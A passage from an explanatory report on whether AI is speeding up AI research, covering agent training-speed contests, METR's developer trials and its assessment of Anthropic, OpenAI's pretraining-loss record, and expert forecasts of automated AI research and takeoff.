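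The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the agents' results underwhelming but noted that newer models could do better. A month later, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the best human entry. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed.

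| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Days to that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended up about 8 percentage points apart after a day. But the newest models clearly did much better than GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 doubled its first day's gain over the following week. Most models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that no longer helped, and went back to failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a bug they had introduced.

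This doesn't show that Fable 5 could improve on the best human work. The agents were looking for improvements in a range where people had already found many, whereas METR's agents started from a recipe that people had spent almost two years optimising. Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method in any run, and couldn't tell whether this was because of the contest or the models.

### Research without a score

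In all the experiments so far, a computer could score each attempt. AI researchers also have to decide which questions to ask and what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus credit for chips. A researcher who had worked on each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

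The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed, although nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that errors would stop them. The papers failed because of the agents' poor judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and abandoned them after negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

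The agents also made poor use of criticism. A separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished drafts never recommended accepting them, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

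Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the papers were clearly poor, and the same failures appeared when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. They had not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's contest. We also don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without writing a publishable paper.

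### Trials with human programmers

AI can also speed up research by helping people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmers could use AI.

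In a study by Becker and colleagues, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. This gap is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which AI companies' staff estimate their own productivity. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that the slowdown would hold for other work or later models. The programmers were working on large projects with strict standards, which they already knew well, and the AI tools dated from early 2025.

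METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect.

The true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR decided that the method had become unreliable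 and that the data were only very weak evidence of how much AI helped.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration". A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was believable for early 2025, but much harder to believe with the models released soon afterwards. One person's impression is weak evidence, especially since participants in that trial misjudged their own speed, but it agrees with the direction of METR's data.

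### Lossy self-improvement

In March 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that AI will help to improve AI without causing a fast takeoff. His essay on the website Interconnects, *Lossy self-improvement*, says that recursive self-improvement in the strong sense needs three things. Models must be able to keep improving themselves, each generation must bring larger gains than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it goes on. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three:

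- Agents are good at improving one score at a time, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a better score is also not always more useful.
- Extra agents bring diminishing returns, because copies of similar models propose similar ideas. One person can direct three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.
- People will still decide who gets the chips, and companies are unlikely to hand billions of dollars of compute to an AI. Lambert considers this a lasting but minor source of friction.

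Lambert accepts that AI will automate engineering and much routine model research. But he expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because he sees no simple way to get from that automation to discoveries such as a new kind of learning. His forecast is hard to test without an agreed scale for capability, but the experiments provide some evidence about his reasons for it.

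The open-ended research study supports Lambert's point about narrow scores. He also recalls AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, which attracted great excitement while he was a doctoral student but never changed his job. Critics also compared autoresearch to AutoML when Karpathy released it. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that one of the main AutoML methods was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. Agents can now try a much wider range of things, though the speedrun agents still spent much of their time adjusting settings.

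Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, but about six months later OpenAI used roughly that many to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. However, a proof is an unusually clear goal, and we don't know whether 1,000 agents would have done almost as well.

Newer models have also improved on several of the discouraging results. On the speedrun, Opus 4.1 made no lasting improvement, Opus 4.8 matched one or two human contributions, and Fable 5 then went far beyond Opus 4.8 in the related contest. A negative result about one model is therefore poor evidence about models released a year later. But these gains came mainly from companies training new models, and the experiments can't show how much AI contributed to that work. They show that AI is getting better at research, which a self-sustaining acceleration would require, but not that AI's own research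 is causing the improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest case in which the system produced by one round carried out the next, and its gains built on one another for a while. In the speedrun, no discovery improved the agent, so the slowdown METR observed is what we should expect from a fixed model that has used up its best ideas. If a company trained its next model with the agents' discoveries, that model might find improvements the old one had missed, but we can't tell from the speedrun whether the gains would then grow or shrink.

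## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

The companies that train AI models hold the best evidence on whether AI's own work is making each new model better. Anthropic and OpenAI published some of it during 2026, and Anthropic let outside researchers examine much more than the public has seen.

### What the companies report

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

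Anthropic also gives every new model the same small research task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain between models is large, but the task has a single measurable goal, and agents do best on tasks of this kind.

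To test judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The improvement between the two models, which were about five months apart, is more informative than the 64% itself. The researcher had gone wrong in every case, so that figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff.

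In September Anthropic began to publish an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Claude led 26% of the work in August, according to Campbell's Engadget article *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and another copy of Claude graded AI's involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). "Leading" means level 4, where Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Less than 1% of the work had reached that level in February. By August Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was at level 5.

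The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it doesn't lead. It could also be smaller if the remaining work includes decisions that everything else waits for. Using Claude to grade its own contribution is also a weakness, even with a separate copy as the judge.

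According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI graph shows that AI use per researcher at the company roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026. The tenth of researchers who used the most AI each used at least $7,500 worth a day, presumably at the prices customers pay. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, but they don't measure research output.

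Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures on code, and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. A company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to make its technology look powerful.

### From lines of code to research

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research also involves thinking, talking to colleagues and waiting for experiments. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves.

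Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure might imply. The simplest version of the model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI (not the β of the growth models). If that share was half, eight times the code with no change in other work raises output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

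This result hardly depends on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would move most of their time out of coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for total code to rise eightfold. The time freed for other work would raise output 2.75 times. If code is a very good replacement, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, AI would need to make each hour only 4.2 times as productive, and output would rise 3.1 times. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold rise in code, which Kwa notes is a coincidence.

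The eightfold figure is less reliable. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, useful output has risen only 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up important code less than unimportant code, researchers are about twice as productive. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold increase from coding agents alone.

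AI speeds up research by less than it raises researchers' productivity, because research also depends on compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research 1.8 times as fast, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace is therefore compatible with a large gain in individual researchers' productivity.

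Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain very unlikely, if it means that the AI is as valuable to the company as having staff who did everything four times as fast. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but estimated that the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. People evidently use some of the extra speed to do less valuable work.

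A randomised trial would be better than any of these measurements, but Becker and colleagues found that too many programmers now refuse to work without AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at these questions is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. METR had a team inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

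METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

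METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that guess, 0.7 of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought that other causes probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

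Outsiders can't check the attribution to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

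This makes METR's independence more important. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that METR exaggerated, but it depends on companies for future access.

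The assessment came out while Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share sale ever. That is less reason to discount it than it might seem, because Anthropic had been publishing lower numbers than METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. A factor of 2 also matters to Anthropic's safety policy, so the company had a motive to stay below it as well as to impress investors.

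The result also surprised sceptics. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's team changed their minds after seeing the private data, which makes their report more credible.

A more basic limit is that AECI combines benchmarks, which consist of well-specified tasks. METR itself calls the link between such tasks and wider abilities uncertain. Anthropic's models also now get nearly everything right on many of the tests. Agents that are very good at improving a score have written poor papers when they had to choose their own methods, so Anthropic's models may not be improving twice as fast at open-ended research.

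### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much. Ajeya Cotra also works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the hidden evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute has not started growing faster, so efficiency has to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to go from two units to four, efficiency has to go from one to three. If efficiency used to contribute two-thirds of progress, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra settles on 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of it.
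2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of each. With no extra chips, doubling output then takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the uplift needed today at roughly 10.

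An uplift of 10 here means researchers do ten days of work in each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the results of applying Cotra's first two steps to the range of METR's estimates, assuming that compute and efficiency used to contribute equally and that AI causes all of the acceleration. In the last column, compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, as it did in Ho and Whitfill's analysis.

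| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithmic efficiency | Labour uplift, if labour and compute matter equally | Labour uplift, if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2.8 | 4.6 | 21 | 97 |

If AI accounts for only 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, the 7.8 in the third row falls to about 6. An uplift of 22 or 97 is hard to believe when people still direct most of the work. So if compute has two-thirds of the weight, AI has probably caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

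Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic staff have informally reported for their own uplift from the latest internal models. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because programmers in the 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. The calculation also isn't evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because that is one of its assumptions. If the cause was a better training method that people would have found anyway, Anthropic could have doubled its pace with only a small uplift from AI.

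### An earlier acceleration

Progress had already sped up once, before AI could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked at four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined score for mathematics, and WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to write a working program without tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. To avoid rewarding curves that merely fit the past, it fitted each one to only the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added one data point and repeated the process.

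Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated, but WeirdML had not. Two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't rule out continuous acceleration. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

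This matters for METR's result because Anthropic may simply have made the same change later than OpenAI, as the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment came out. On the ECI, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's doubling and AI research assistants caused Anthropic's, we might expect OpenAI, which has both, to have sped up twice, but each company's rate has doubled only once.

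This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation. It fits METR's own view that other causes contributed in late 2025, as well as the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. METR answers that AI now sustains the faster pace even if it didn't start it, but the evidence for that is in the part Anthropic removed.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Progress in OpenAI's models does seem to have sped up a second time, but on a different measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next fragment, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. A perfect predictor would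 have a loss of zero.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks major advances in pretraining could conceivably come in an avalanche as early as 2027.

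*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take over three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

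The factor of seven is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from what it did after pretraining.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to be doing the research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its problems, the company could apply all that work together, on chips it had already bought. Spread over the roughly three and a half years it took, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.043 a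 year, which is only twice the old rate and about a quarter of the new one. If this explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. If the fall continues at the same rate through 2027, delayed work will be a much less convincing explanation.

The measure has its own problems. OpenAI tests its models on a fairly small sample of its own code, and Ord worries that the way OpenAI measured the curve might explain its shape. Newer models also divide text into different fragments than older models do, which changes the average unless OpenAI corrected for it.

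Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At Anthropic's pace before October 2025, that difference represents well over a year of progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same criticism while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

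OpenAI's capability scores accelerated in 2024 while its loss was almost flat, and the loss began falling faster in 2026. This looks more like two separate improvements, first in reinforcement learning and then in pretraining, than a single feedback loop speeding up. AI may still have contributed a lot to the pretraining improvement, since agents were doing much of the work by 2026.

### A one-off speed-up and a compounding one

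A year of faster progress can come about in several ways, with very different consequences. Suppose a company's models gained 15 points a year on a capability index, then gained 30 in the year after some change. The company might have made a single large jump and then returned to its old pace, or it might have doubled its pace permanently. Its pace might also be compounding, with each half-year's gain 1.5 times the last. The table shows the total gain in each case.

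| Months since the change | No change | One jump, then the old pace | Pace doubled for good | Compounding pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 57 |
| 24 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 97.5 |

All three companies score 30 after a year, and METR had roughly a year of data. Only their scores during that year differ, and those are noisy. A year later, the company with compounding progress has gained more than twice as much as the one that jumped.

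A one-time jump alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was the same before and after it. The unreleased models that METR included continue the steeper line and raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one also fits quite well. dprkay also notes that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major cause of the speedup.

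A permanent doubling doesn't require a self-sustaining loop either. In the example of the compiler that speeds itself up, each gain led to another one-fifth as large, and the total came to 1.25 times the first gain. If each gain in AI leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice the first gain. A company whose staff and chips keep growing at the usual rate would then progress twice as fast as it would without the loop, but progress would slow if that growth stopped. The pace compounds by itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large.

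Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop is far from that point. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), an essay from September, before METR's assessment, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

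Naam and Cotra both hold that a company needs ever more research labour to stay at the same pace. Cotra concludes from this that the uplift must already be very large, while Naam expects that the uplift will only be enough to maintain the current pace.

METR's figures count against Naam's estimate that the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs. A loop that weak would make algorithmic progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run, while Cotra's figure of 2 to 3 times would require half to two-thirds of the necessary strength. Naam could reply that part of the acceleration comes from reinforcement learning, or that handing the coding to AI is a one-off gain whose effect will fade as ideas get harder to find.

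Reports from Anthropic's staff are closer to Naam's figure. Their estimate of their own uplift rose from about 4 in March to about 12 by early November. METR's trend line rises 29 AECI points a year, which implies that models improved by about 18 points in that time, so uplift rose by a little over 6% per point. If compute matters as much as labour, research effort rose by about 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15%, five times that rate. This is only a rough check, because it assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as one on the ECI and that staff exaggerated equally on both occasions.

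The evidence so far is consistent with a feedback loop that speeds up progress substantially but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The next year of scores should show whether the loop is getting stronger. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times, which would be an early sign of compounding. METR has seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, which might help settle the question, but it could not publish them.

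## Surveys and forecasts

METR's measurements cover about a year at one company, so predicting the next few years takes judgement as well as data. Informed people disagree widely. Some expect AI to surpass the best AI researchers in 2027, while the median expert on one large panel doesn't expect AI to outperform professionals in every office job until about 2050. The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones, and partly because the panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic came out.

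### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

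The study doesn't report how many interviewees expected an intelligence explosion. Doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, so at least 11 people had such doubts and still ranked automated AI research among the worst risks. Eleven interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between running experiments and deciding which ones are worth running, and they often expected the second to be harder to automate.

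Most company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. One former company researcher explained that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections to fast progress proved wrong. An academic said that raising the subject at a university could get you derided as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that AI companies have an incentive to impress investors. The interviews don't show how much of the company researchers' confidence comes from inside knowledge, because people who already believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies.

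The percentages don't represent the field as a whole. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited didn't take part, and the team found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The team also used Claude to sort participants' positions for some results, including the comparison of company and academic views.

Some participants named milestones that would change their minds, and AI has arguably reached two of them. One was AI that could write 10,000 lines of correct code. In 2026, agents translated a program about 50 times that long, though translating is easier than designing. The other was AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which is roughly Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026.

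### Panels of forecasters

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

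The forecasters then imagined that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Both groups would have learned little from AI succeeding on an existing benchmark of day-long research tasks, since many of them already expected that by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy use within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI would match people at most work, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects.

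We can't yet say who was right about the acceleration. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old pace, they made two years' worth of progress in the past year. To make six years' worth of progress in two years, the company would need to make four years' worth in the next year.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel. Its panelists answered questions about a broad form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

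The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century lowers the experts' chance by 2050 to about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

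The definition of AGI makes these dates late, because AI could take over AI research years before it outperformed professionals in every other office job or became cheap enough to qualify. Panelists are also forecasting when most of them will agree that AGI has arrived, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to recognise it should give a later date than for AGI itself.

The panel was too cautious in forecasting METR's time horizon (the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete with 80% reliability) for the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

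### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI going from excellent programming to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that speed in *Takeoff Forecast* by assuming that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027 and making two guesses about each later milestone. The first was how long human researchers would need to reach it without help from AI, using a fixed supply of chips. The second was a research multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up progress in software. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it.

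| Milestone | Research multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human one | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
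| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best people at every mental task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Four years of human work would take nearly ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. In the simulation, the multiplier rises gradually from 5 to 25, and the first step takes about four months.

The first multiplier is only 5 because programming is just one part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder would speed up programming about a hundredfold, but people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. The multiplier of 25 is based mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

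Humans working without AI would need a total of 118 years for the three stages, which the forecast expects to take 13 months. If the multiplier stayed at 5 throughout, the same work would take almost 24 years. The one-year takeoff therefore depends on the later multipliers, which are estimates for systems that nobody has seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied heavily on intuition. Their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

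### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, a single model covering the whole period. It estimates when AI will automate coding, then when AI will match people's "research taste" (their judgement about which experiments to run), and then how quickly progress will accelerate. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

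The new model's dates depended heavily on an uncertain assumption about whether the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the model has 33 adjustable numbers, and changing only the one that sets this assumption could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model, with eight adjustable numbers, gave a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. In most of its simulations, research output in 2035 was 300 to 3,000 times as high as it would otherwise be.

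In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would mean full automation. The amount above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which would put full automation in spring 2028. If it doubled every three and a half months, the date would be late 2027. If uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be 2030.

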